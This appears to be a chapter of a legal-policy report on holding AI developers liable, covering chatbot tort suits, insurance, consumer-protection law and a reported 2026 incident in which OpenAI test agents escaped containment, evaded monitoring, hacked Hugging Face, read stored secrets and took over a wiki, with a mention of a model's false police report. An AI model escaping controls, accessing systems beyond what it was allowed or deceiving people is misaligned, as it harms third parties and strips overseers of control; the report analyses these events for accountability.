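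Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June on a product-liability theory and has opened a criminal investigation. Meyer (2026), in *It's Time to Hold AI Companies Liable*, links his action to the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which a gunman who had been exchanging messages with ChatGPT killed two people. The widow of one victim has filed her own suit in federal court.

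| Case | What a court has decided | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Most claims could proceed (May 2025) | Settlement announced in January |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | No reported ruling on liability | Apparently pending |
| Tumbler Ridge, 41 suits | OpenAI must release the chats; nothing on liability | Motion to dismiss pending |
| Florida's suit against OpenAI | No reported ruling on liability | In state court as of October |
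| Florida State University widow's suit | No reported ruling on liability | Both sides have argued the motion to dismiss in writing |

### Negligence

A plaintiff in a negligence case has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and by doing so caused damage that the law compensates.

The defendants in *Garcia* argued that they owed Sewell no duty because they had no special relationship with him. The judge partly agreed. A hospital that confines a patient takes on a duty to prevent his suicide, but nobody at the app company had custody of Sewell. Florida law also imposes a duty on anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others and who can control that risk. Garcia's allegations met that test because she described warnings about the technology that the companies had received before the app's release. The same reasoning would fit frontier developers rather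 well, since they publish long accounts of how their models might cause a disaster, but it is only one trial judge's reading of Florida law.

The Tumbler Ridge victims will find it harder to show that OpenAI owed them a duty because they were not its customers. American law does not usually require anyone to protect strangers from other people's crimes. California made an exception in 1976, in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, for psychotherapists whose patients threaten others. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, argues that ChatGPT played a therapist-like role for the killer. OpenAI replies that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist (McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). OpenAI probably has the stronger argument on this point. The plaintiffs would do better to argue that the company helped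 create the danger through what ChatGPT told the killer, because then they would not need an exception.

Judge Learned Hand put the test for breach into algebra in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose. If a precaution costs *B*, and it would prevent a loss of size *L* that otherwise has probability *P*, then leaving it out is careless when

*B* < *P* × *L*.

In a chatbot case, a jury can weigh the burden of a precaution against the expected loss, because interrupting a conversation with a suicidal teenager takes little effort and the loss is a life. For a catastrophe, one expert might put the probability at one in a hundred and another at one in a million, which changes the expected loss by a factor of 10,000. When courts can't make this calculation, they often look to industry custom, but they aren't bound by it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a tug owner was held liable for two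 barges lost in a storm that a working radio would have warned of, even though few tugs carried radios. A developer therefore could not defend itself merely by showing that its rivals tested their models just as little.

Liability can also depend on what the company knew. Erie Meyer, a former chief technologist of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, compares the chatbot cases to the litigation against tobacco companies, which centered on what executives knew and hid. In *Garcia*, the judge relied on Google employees' research into the dangers of its models when she allowed a claim that Google had knowingly assisted the app's maker. A company that had never studied those dangers would have left less evidence. Negligence law also covers risks that a company should have known about, but that is harder to prove than knowledge recorded in a memo.

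To prove causation, a plaintiff generally has to show that the harm would not have happened anyway. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay seeing a doctor until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). He would have to show that he relied on the advice and that earlier treatment would have helped. If a criminal used a frontier model in a cyberattack, the victims would have to show that he could not have carried it out without that model, although he might have been able to use an open-weight model instead.

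Developers also argue that a user's crime breaks the chain of causation. As a rule it does so only if the crime was not reasonably foreseeable. After a boy killed three fellow students in Kentucky in 1997, families sued the makers of video games, films and websites he had used, and a federal appeals court threw out the case in 2002 because those companies could not have foreseen what he would do. OpenAI makes a similar argument about the Florida State gunman, saying that it could not have known his plans (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). That will be difficult to repeat in the Tumbler Ridge cases if the plaintiffs can prove what they allege, namely that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and wanted to contact the Canadian authorities. (OpenAI says it concluded that the threat fell below its threshold for calling the police.)

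Arguing that the harm was unforeseeable might not protect a frontier developer either. Companies test whether their models help with hacking because they expect some customers to try it. And when a model escapes during the developer's own tests, there is no criminal to blame. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* lists several such incidents, including a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents that hacked into Hugging Face and a Gemini model that broke into three companies in May. Tort claims may therefore be stronger when an agent escapes than when a criminal misuses a model.

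The last element, damage, can rule out many claims. Courts readily compensate physical injury and damaged property, but they are reluctant to compensate people who have only lost money. In 2019 the California Supreme Court refused to let businesses near a huge gas leak recover the income they lost when residents moved away. A cyberattack that closed ports for a month might cost the economy many billions of dollars, and most of those who lost money could not sue for it. The damages available also depend on where a case is heard. The Tumbler Ridge families want their cases to stay in California partly because, they say, British Columbia's wrongful-death rules could limit some of them to little more than funeral costs.

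### Product liability

Someone who sues over a defective product can often win without proving that the maker was careless. But this rule covers only products, and courts have generally refused to treat words and ideas as products. A novel, for example, doesn't count as defective if a reader copies a murder from it.

The judge in *Garcia* treated the app as a product only to the extent that the harm came from its design, such as its failure to check ages or its characters' human mannerisms, rather than from the ideas the characters expressed. She drew on an earlier Florida case in which a court treated Lyft's app as a product after it allegedly distracted a driver. This distinction between design and ideas may not last long. Everything a language model writes results from how its developer trained it, so a good lawyer can attribute almost any harmful answer to a design flaw, such as a missing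 filter.

Courts commonly use two tests for a design defect. Under the first, a product is defective if it was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. That test suits a companion app for teenagers, but ordinary consumers have no particular expectations about a model's resistance to bioterrorists. The second test weighs the design's risks against its benefits, and usually requires the plaintiff to point to a safer design that was practical. The comparison is between the model as sold and the same model with, say, a better filter on biology questions, so a developer can't win just by pointing to everything useful the model does. The plaintiff would still need experts to show that the filter would have stopped the attacker.

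Failure to warn is a separate claim. Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known of its dangers, and the judge accepted that as sufficient. Warnings do almost nothing to prevent catastrophes. Telling users that a model can help make a pathogen doesn't protect the people who would catch the disease, and it might attract someone who wants to make one.

The European Union's revised product-liability law counts software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The AI LEAD Act, a bipartisan Senate bill from 2025, would do much the same in the United States but has not become law.

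### Free speech, section 230 and arbitration

Developers have several defences that could end a case before anyone argues about carelessness. Character Technologies relied mainly on the First Amendment. According to AEI, it cited a long line of rulings that dismissed negligence and product claims against media companies over harmful speech. The judge was "not prepared to hold" that a chatbot's output is speech, at least that early in the case, because it was unclear that any human had chosen to express anything. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, from the free-speech group FIRE, calls her analysis cursory. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), a post on Eric Goldman's law blog, warns that early wins like this one may give plaintiffs false hope.

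OpenAI now makes the same free-speech argument about Tumbler Ridge, comparing chatbot conversations to books and video games. The Florida State widow is contesting that argument in her own case (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). If OpenAI wins, many chatbot suits will fail. The effect on frontier risks would be smaller, because an agent that breaks into a computer is acting rather than speaking.

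Section 230, which Teachout blames for the industry's habits, protects companies only from liability for information that someone else provided. A chatbot composes its own answers, so the protection is a poor fit, and the two legislators who wrote it have said that it does not cover generative AI. It is also hard to combine with a free-speech defence. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that TikTok's video recommendations were the company's own speech and so fell outside section 230. A court could apply the same reasoning to a developer that calls its model's answers its own speech. The Supreme Court has not settled the point.

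Arbitration clauses are a more practical obstacle for ordinary users. OpenAI's standard terms send most American customers' disputes to a private arbitrator and rule out class actions, unless the customer opts out in time. A judge recently refused to let Microsoft force ChatGPT users into arbitration (Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*), although that was an antitrust case. Minors can often cancel such contracts, as Garcia tried to do on her son's behalf. A shooting victim who never signed up has not agreed to the terms at all. Most victims of a catastrophe would also be bystanders, so arbitration would hardly matter there.

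### Shavell's four conditions

Even if the courts resolve all of these questions in favour of plaintiffs, lawsuits might still be the wrong tool for some harms. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), by the economist Steven Shavell, lists four factors for deciding when they are: who knows most about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether the injurer might escape suit, and what each system costs to run.

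Liability works better than regulation if companies understand their risks better than officials do, because it lets the companies choose the precautions. This fits chatbot injuries well, since OpenAI has the conversations, the flags and the staff who read them. With catastrophes, the developer still knows its model best, but government specialists have some of the knowledge about weapons and hacking, and nobody can reliably estimate the risk. Outsiders learn little from incident reports in the meantime, since California's frontier-model law requires only a date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. LawAI thinks the Hugging Face breach probably did not have to be reported.

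The two kinds of harm differ most in whether the developer could pay for them. A large developer can compensate a family, or 41 sets of plaintiffs, but it could not compensate a continent for a pandemic. Shavell's reasoning favours regulation in the second case, because a company will not spend money to avoid losses that fall on others.

An injurer may escape suit when the harm is spread thinly, appears years later, or is hard to trace. Chat logs make individual injuries unusually easy to trace, once a court orders the company to produce them. In early December the judge in the Tumbler Ridge cases ordered OpenAI to release the killer's conversations with most redactions removed (The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026); The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*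 (2026)). The lawsuits thus achieved something useful that no official had done, though the order came ten months after the shooting. Tort law would work less well against slightly bad advice given to millions of people, since few of them would find it worth suing, or against an engineered disease whose maker had wiped his computer, since the harm would be hard to trace.

Liability usually costs less to administer than regulation, because courts spend money only after somebody gets hurt, while a regulator has to examine everyone. Inspecting thousands of chatbot products would be very expensive, but there are only a handful of frontier developers to inspect. Shavell recommended using both systems, in proportions that depend on the risk. By his conditions, chatbot injuries belong mostly to the courts. For catastrophes, developers' limited ability to pay favors regulation, and the chance that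 they would escape suit probably does too. The other two conditions are more evenly balanced.

### When the developer cannot pay

Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it could not pay the damages a court might award. The invented figures below describe a developer worth $20 billion whose work has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm.

| | Society | Developer |
|---|---|---|
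| Loss if the disaster happens | $1 trillion | $20 billion |
| Expected loss per year | $100 million | $2 million |
| Value of halving the risk, per year | $50 million | $1 million |

Suppose a safeguard that halves the risk costs $10 million a year. Under Hand's test, leaving it out would be careless, since it would prevent $50 million a year in expected harm. But it would reduce the developer's expected liability by only $1 million a year. Even if the safeguard removed liability altogether, as reasonable care does under negligence law, the developer would save only $2 million. A court could correctly find the developer careless after the disaster, but the victims would still collect only 2% of their losses.

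The calculation leaves out executives' consciences and the harm a catastrophe could do to them personally. It may also understate the developer's wealth. Investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in October 2025, and at that value halving the risk would be worth $25 million a year to the company, enough to justify the safeguard. However, most of an AI company's value rests on expected future profits, and a catastrophe could wipe those out, leaving plaintiffs much less to collect.

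The same figures are also a problem for supporters of a regulator. Mark Thomas's 300 engineers would cost $300 million a year, so they would have to halve the risk at six such developers to break even. They would easily pay for themselves if the yearly risk were 1 in 1,000, but would be a waste of money if it were 1 in a million.

### Strict liability, insurance and punitive damages

Supporters of tort law have proposed several reforms, including strict liability, which would make a developer pay for harm even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. Courts already apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. They could extend it to frontier models if they found that the danger remained high despite reasonable care and that the activity was not in common use, or a legislature could extend it by statute. Plaintiffs would then not have to argue over what a careful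 developer would have done, which is their biggest problem in cases about new kinds of accidents. But strict liability would not ease the judgment-proof problem. In the worked example, the developer's expected loss is $2 million a year with or without it.

Compulsory insurance would directly provide money for damages, but it would need a statute. Congress has required it of nuclear operators since 1957, and today, if damages from an accident exceed the plant's own policy, every reactor owner must contribute to a common fund. A similar fund for AI would give each developer a reason to watch the others. An insurer that had to pay for a disaster would also do some of a regulator's work, because it would want to inspect a model before covering it and charge careless developers more.

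The difficulty with requiring insurance is the amount of cover needed. Suppose the hypothetical developer had to carry $100 billion of cover, at a premium equal to the expected cost, and the insurer gave full credit for safeguards. Halving the risk would then be worth $6 million a year to the developer, up from $1 million but still less than the cost of the safeguard. Covering the whole $1 trillion would take more capital than all the world's reinsurers had in 2025.

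Actual policies are nowhere near that size. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for AI risks, which would be 0.03% of the loss in the example, though one of the paper's sources said the figure was too high. Some insurers have also been moving to exclude AI risks. In November 2025 the paper reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to offer AI exclusions. Since January 2026 American insurers have been able to use standard wording from Verisk, an industry data company, that excludes generative AI from general business policies. Specialist insurers do sell AI policies, mostly to businesses that use AI and want protection against its errors.

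In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts add punitive damages when a developer causes a small accident that could have been a catastrophe. The developer would pay part of the cost of a potential catastrophe after each such accident, while it still had the money.

The invented developer would leave $980 billion of a $1 trillion disaster unpaid. At a 1 in 10,000 chance each year, that is an expected $98 million a year. Suppose the same carelessness also causes a near-catastrophe about once in 100 years, with $50 million of actual damage. To charge the developer for the missing $98 million a year, a court would have to award $9.8 billion in punitive damages each time. The developer could pay that, and a safeguard that halved both kinds of accident would then save it about $50 million a year,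 the same as it saves society. If near-catastrophes came only once in 1,000 years, the award would have to be $98 billion, which the developer could not pay. The scheme also requires the two kinds of accident to share a cause. Otherwise the developer could fix whatever caused the small ones and leave the large risk alone.

American courts would have to change substantially to do this. They normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, a requirement Weil would drop. The Supreme Court also held in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation, and a $9.8 billion award would be 196 times the $50 million in compensation. At nine times, the developer's yearly cost would rise by only $4.5 million. A legislature could remove the malice requirement but not the constitutional limit, although it could try to impose a tax or civil fine for near-catastrophes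 instead. A plaintiff would also have to take the case to judgment, and a developer facing such an award would offer almost any plaintiff a generous settlement, as Google and Character.AI may have done with much less at stake. The threat of the award would still make settlements more expensive, so some deterrence would remain.

### Rulings and prices to watch

The ruling on OpenAI's motion in the Tumbler Ridge cases could come first. If the judge finds that OpenAI owed no duty to people who never used ChatGPT, and an appeals court agrees, a frontier developer's potential victims would lose most of their claims in California unless the legislature acts. If she lets the suits proceed, a jury may eventually decide whether a user's crime breaks the chain of causation when the company had already flagged the user. A settlement would leave both questions unresolved.

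The class action over the Hugging Face breach tests liability for frontier models more directly, because OpenAI's own agents did the damage. It could show whether courts will compensate victims who lost data or business but were not physically injured. It might also be the first case in which a court could seriously consider punitive damages on Weil's theory.

None of these rulings would show that a developer could pay for a catastrophe. An insurance quotation would be better evidence of that. If a group of insurers offered a frontier developer tens of billions of dollars of cover, at a price that fell when the developer added safeguards, liability would reach much further than it does now. If insurers refused at any price, legislators who want to rely on lawsuits would have to say who pays for the damage the developer can't cover.

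## What fraud, consumer-protection and computer-crime law can reach

A tort suit needs an injured person who can prove the harm and is willing to sue, but the FTC, the SEC, prosecutors and state attorneys general can act without such a person. They can demand a company's internal records, and some of the statutes they enforce apply before anyone has lost money.

### What officials have to prove

Imagine a developer that tells customers its AI agents cannot get out of their test environment, although its engineers have watched them do it.

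A customer who sues for fraud has to show that the developer made a false statement about something important, that it knew the statement was false or didn't care whether it was true, and that the customer relied on it and lost money. The developer might escape liability if its engineers knew the statement was false but never told the people who wrote the advertisement. Prosecutors charging wire fraud don't have to show that anyone believed the lie, because the crime is the scheme to defraud, but they do have to prove intent beyond a reasonable doubt.

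Deception under section 5 of the FTC Act is much easier to prove. Under the FTC's 1983 policy, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and it matters to their choices. The FTC could win against this developer even if the marketing staff believed their claims and no customer lost money.

Under the test Congress added to the FTC Act in 1994, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The test does not require the company to have made any statement, so a company that said nothing about its test environment could still break the law by running dangerous tests carelessly. The FTC has used this power against companies with poor computer security. In 2015 a federal appeals court allowed its lawsuit against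 the hotel company Wyndham to proceed, which it had brought after hackers stole the card details of more than 600,000 guests.

The penalties are weaker than the tests for liability. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for its first violation of section 5. It usually obtains an order, often lasting 20 years, and can then seek more than $50,000 for each breach. A 2021 Supreme Court decision also made it much harder for the agency to win refunds for consumers. Some states can be tougher. Florida's statute, for instance, allows penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation, including the first.

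### False claims and dangerous products

These are some of the main cases against companies over AI products.

| Case | Accusation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Delphia (SEC, March 2024) | An investment adviser falsely said it used AI and its clients' data to choose investments | $225,000 penalty |
| Pieces Technologies (Texas, September 2024) | The company overstated the accuracy of software that summarises hospital patients' records | Settlement without payment |
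| DoNotPay (FTC, September 2024) | The company sold a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human one | $193,000; order final in February 2025 |
| Rytr (FTC, September 2024) | The company sold a writing tool that could produce fake customer reviews | Order final in December 2024; FTC set it aside in December 2025 |
| Workado (FTC, April 2025) | The company advertised 98% accuracy for an AI-text detector that scored 53% in a test | Order without payment |

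The sums are tiny by the standards of frontier developers, and the cases involved small companies. Most concern a product that did less than its seller promised. In a larger securities case, prosecutors and the SEC charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, in April 2025. They said he had raised more than $42 million by telling investors that AI completed the app's purchases, when workers in the Philippines were completing them by hand.

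The FTC's case against Rytr bears on dangerous capabilities because the agency objected to what customers could do with the tool. Subscribers could generate detailed reviews of products they had never used, and some produced thousands. The agency called the service unfair and barred the company from selling a review generator. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chairman, dissented, arguing that a company should not be punished for a tool with lawful uses merely because some customers might commit fraud with it. A year later the agency set the order aside for much the same reasons.

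A frontier model is also a tool with many lawful uses, so the reversal suggests that the current FTC would hesitate to call a model unfair merely because a criminal could misuse it. The reversal does not settle how a court would rule, because the unfairness test weighs the size of the injury, and a successful attack on a hospital does far more harm than a fake product review.

A more basic limit is that deception law compares a company's claims with its product, so a company can sell something very dangerous without deceiving anyone if it admits the danger. Anthropic's amended prospectus warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to insure against a catastrophic AI incident, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). An investor who bought shares after reading that could hardly say that Anthropic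 had hidden the risk.

California's frontier-model law narrows this gap a little. It bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the attorney general does not need to find a misled customer. Since the law also requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, they cannot avoid liability by saying nothing. A company with a weak but honest framework would still comply with this rule.

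### How far enforcement follows the officeholder

Federal officials of both parties have pursued false claims about AI. The FTC's commissioners voted unanimously under President Biden to bring the DoNotPay case. Under President Trump, the agency finalised that case and began the Workado case, and prosecutors charged Nate's founder.

FTC commissioners split three to two along party lines in the Rytr case. Before the agency reversed its decision, Trump removed its two Democratic commissioners, including Rebecca Slaughter, who challenged her removal in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The agency cited Trump's AI Action Plan, which required it to review orders that burdened AI innovation, as one reason for the reversal. According to National Law Review, the FTC proposed a policy in July 2026 on AI companies that manipulate a system's behaviour in ways that go against consumers' expectations of objectivity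 and accuracy. The proposal fits the administration's campaign against political bias in models and has little to do with security risks, such as a model helping someone attack a power station.

Politics doesn't explain everything, though. Lina Khan now says that existing law can reach dangerous AI products. The FTC opened an investigation of OpenAI in July 2023, when she ran the agency, but had not brought a case by the time she left 18 months later. Consumer-protection cases against frontier developers may be hard to build.

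State attorneys general have been bolder, including many in Trump's party. In its suit against OpenAI, the Florida Department of Legal Affairs, led by Republican attorney general James Uthmeier, also accuses the company of breaking the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. It blames OpenAI's misrepresentations and careless release of ChatGPT for harms ranging from mass shootings and suicides to the collection of children's data. Florida's criminal investigation has led to no reported charges.

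On 14 October eight more states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Seven of their attorneys general are Republicans. Bernard and Hendrix found that the suits share lawyers and long identical passages, and that many of the accusations resemble those Meta had settled in August over teenagers' use of social media. The suits give some support to Zephyr Teachout's argument that it is harder to win over many enforcers than one. But most of the accusations concern how a consumer product affects its users, which attorneys general already know how to litigate.

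On 28 September Uthmeier also asked the court for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). If he won, a judge would use a consumer-protection statute to impose something close to a licensing system on one company. The judge would also have to decide who counts as independent and what they should check, without a regulator's staff.

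### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got onto the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). About 700 agents took part, apparently to get data that would improve their scores. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have told them to attack Hugging Face.

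The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories, much of it within 13 hours. They also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI. These figures come from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, as cited in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

The report's dates matter more to a lawyer. An OpenAI team noticed in late May that models in testing were reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised another alert, and on-call staff decided the test could continue. According to a complaint that Bot Mutiny summarises, OpenAI took a compromised system offline on 5 July and resumed testing two days later. The agents attacked Hugging Face on 10 and 11 July. OpenAI says that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier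 response".

### Did anyone intend to break in?

The main federal computer-crime statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, punishes a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and obtains information from it. For some of its offences, the person need only cause damage recklessly, or cause any damage at all, but must still have accessed the computer intentionally.

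Computer-crime law works well against a criminal who uses a model to break into a bank's computers. He chose the target, and it makes no difference whether he or an AI wrote the attack code.

OpenAI's position is different because its staff meant to run a hacking test in a closed environment. If an employee had broken into Hugging Face to help the company, a court could have attributed his intent to OpenAI. According to the complaint, the agents described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical" in some of their written reasoning. That reasoning can't easily substitute for an employee's intent, because an AI agent is not a legal person and no American court appears to have convicted a company based on its software's intent.

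A prosecutor could instead try to rely on the staff's knowledge, after May, that agents might get out. A jury might think it reckless to have carried on. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator who opened an inquiry in September, called the leadership's decisions reckless (Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). But knowing that agents might break into somebody's computer is not the same as intending it. Unless emails emerge showing that managers expected and accepted such an attack, a federal prosecution looks unlikely to succeed. If it happened again, OpenAI would find it harder to say that the attack was unexpected.

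California law makes it somewhat easier to hold a company responsible for what its AI agents do. The state's computer-crime law covers anyone who knowingly and without permission "causes to be accessed" another's computer. That wording fits a company that sets agents running more closely than the federal wording does. A state law in force since January also stops a defendant from arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously.

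Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, combined the two when it sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, CNBC reported that this appeared to be the first public case to try to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

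The ban on blaming the AI removes a defense, but LASST still has to show that OpenAI acted knowingly. The ban also applies to AI that allegedly harmed "the plaintiff", and the agents broke into Hugging Face, not LASST. LASST's own injury is the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing regulators and the public. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023, when it let a doctors' association sue an insurer after the association diverted staff time to oppose the insurer's policy. LASST therefore has a reasonable chance of showing that it was harmed.

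The plaintiff is asking for an injunction, not damages, so a victory would compensate nobody. The injunction would forbid OpenAI from *knowingly* causing unauthorized access to computers, by its own acts or through its agents, which the law already forbids. The main difference would be that a judge could punish a repeat as contempt of court, but only after the two sides had argued again about what the company knew.

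### Unfairness, and the missing plaintiff

An unfairness claim does not require proof of intent. The FTC could argue that continuing the test after two warnings was likely to injure Hugging Face's users, and that they could not protect themselves from agents they had never heard of. OpenAI would reply that testing for hacking ability benefits everyone, because developers need to know what a model can do before they sell it. That is true, but the same test in a properly sealed environment would have had the same benefit.

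The FTC would also have to show substantial harm to consumers, which would be harder because it is unclear how much any user of Hugging Face lost. It could also have trouble writing an order that a court would uphold. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order requiring a medical laboratory, LabMD, to maintain a reasonable security programme, because the order did not specify what the laboratory had to do. An order to keep agents "reasonably contained" might fail for the same reason. To write a more specific one, the FTC would need a technical standard for containing agents, and Stavros Gadinis says nobody has written that kind of document.

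The most promising case would be a negligence suit against OpenAI by Hugging Face, which could cite the warnings in May and June as evidence of carelessness. Khan thinks OpenAI could be liable for this breach, but doubts that Hugging Face would sue.

So far she has been right. Tyler Whitmer, who founded LASST, told WIRED that his group acted because the "obvious potential plaintiff", Hugging Face, had not, which he attributed to unspecified "structural reasons". One is probably that OpenAI distributes its open-weight models through Hugging Face, whose business depends on good relations with AI developers. Another may be that a lawsuit would let OpenAI's lawyers question Hugging Face in detail about its own security. Hugging Face still has until at least 2028 to sue.

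This is a serious problem for relying on private suits to police frontier developers. The breach had an identifiable victim with good lawyers and something close to a confession from the other side, and few cases are likely to be more favourable. If the victim still prefers not to sue, the deterrent has to come from officials or from groups like LASST, which can ask for much less.

### Investigations and suits to date

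Officials have mostly been gathering evidence. In early August, fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the breach, including notes one agent had left for itself about escaping its controls (Stan, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Alabama opened an investigation of the company and Sam Altman on 24 August (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026) and served a subpoena. California followed with its own investigation in September and a subpoena at the start of October (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). At about the same time, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating several AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

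Delaware's subpoena became public on 2 November, a year after the state approved OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit structure (Baker (2026), in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). Delaware has unusual leverage because it and California obtained commitments from OpenAI in return for letting the conversion go ahead. One was that a safety committee of the nonprofit's board could halt the release of a model. If OpenAI broke these commitments, the two states could enforce them without a new statute.

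On 12 November four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's unfair-competition law. Their complaint also lists later incidents, including an Anthropic model's false report to the Philadelphia police. The groups want the court to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). No federal bill in circulation goes that far. A state judge is very unlikely to freeze an industry under a general business statute, but could conceivably issue a narrower order about testing.

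As of early December, no prosecutor appears to have charged OpenAI or any of its staff over the breach, and no settlement or court ruling on liability has become public.

### Duties to report an incident

Attorneys general could ask for OpenAI's records because they knew about the breach, and they knew largely because the two companies chose to disclose it. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, calls that willingness a weak foundation for a security regime. He describes a talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August in which OpenAI staff explained how the agents had escaped monitoring. The report three weeks later added that people at OpenAI had seen earlier warning signs, which is much more damaging in court.

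The main incident-reporting rules for frontier models differ in their deadlines and penalties, but they share a gap.

| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
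| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Was the breach reportable? | Probably not | Probably not | Law not yet in force |

Under the EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, the vague deadline becomes five days for cybersecurity breaches and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The reports must also include far more than California's. A developer has to analyse the root cause, including the model's outputs and any safeguards that failed, and describe related patterns such as near misses (act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*).

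But Küsters points out that the EU act excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, and that the reporting duty applies to models already on it. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that an internal-only research model was mainly responsible for the breach. However, Axios reported that GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. If OpenAI was already selling Sol in Europe, regulators could argue that Sol's involvement brought the breach under the reporting duty. The European Commission has not said publicly that it accepts this argument.

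California's law applies to models in internal use, and the largest developers must regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks those models pose. But the breach may not meet the law's definition of a reportable incident. A loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury, and the breach caused neither. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI's agents were in a hacking test, and lawyers could dispute whether it was designed to do that.

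Even a good reporting rule depends on the developer noticing the incident. OpenAI's agents also took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and posted on it about 18,000 times. Outside researchers discovered the activity. OpenAI did report that incident to the Commission, but the Commission will not say when it received the report.

### Would certification have helped?

A certificate required before public release would not have stopped the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI never released the model that did most of the damage, so it would never have submitted that model for certification. Sol is an even stronger counterexample to release review, because OpenAI had changed it under pressure from the White House before releasing it. Changes to the public version offer little protection in a test where the developer deliberately turns safeguards down.

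Compulsory testing could create more opportunities for such accidents, because testers have to let a model try to hack to find out whether it can, often without the safeguards that customers will get. A standards body that tested every frontier model would run the same kind of experiment that went wrong at OpenAI, and would need better containment than OpenAI had.

Certifying the developer's testing procedures would have been more useful. An examiner who inspected the test environment in spring might have found the weakness, and a binding rule could have required OpenAI to stop after the first escape in May. Among the plans for an industry body, Mark Thomas's proposal comes closest to this because it covers models used only internally, but a single safety test of the model would not have been enough. The crucial decision, on 27 June, was to let the evaluation continue. To change it, an outsider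 would have needed to see the alert within hours and have the power to stop the test.

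## How industry self-regulators have performed

Stockbrokers, chemical companies and nuclear operators have set up bodies to police their own industries, and American aircraft makers do much of the government's certification work on their own planes. The evidence on how well these arrangements work is uneven. Only the studies of the chemical industry compare members with similar companies that didn't join, which is the best way to tell whether membership helped.

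### Stockbrokers

Supporters of a FINRA for AI usually have today's arrangement in mind, with a strong SEC behind the private regulator. The Cato Institute recounts that the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 originally left the stock exchanges to make and enforce most of their own rules. William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC later in the decade, wanted the government to keep a shotgun "behind the door, loaded, well oiled, cleaned, ready for use" but hoped it would never fire it. The Maloney Act of 1938 extended this approach to brokers who traded outside the exchanges. They formed the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which became part of FINRA in 2007.

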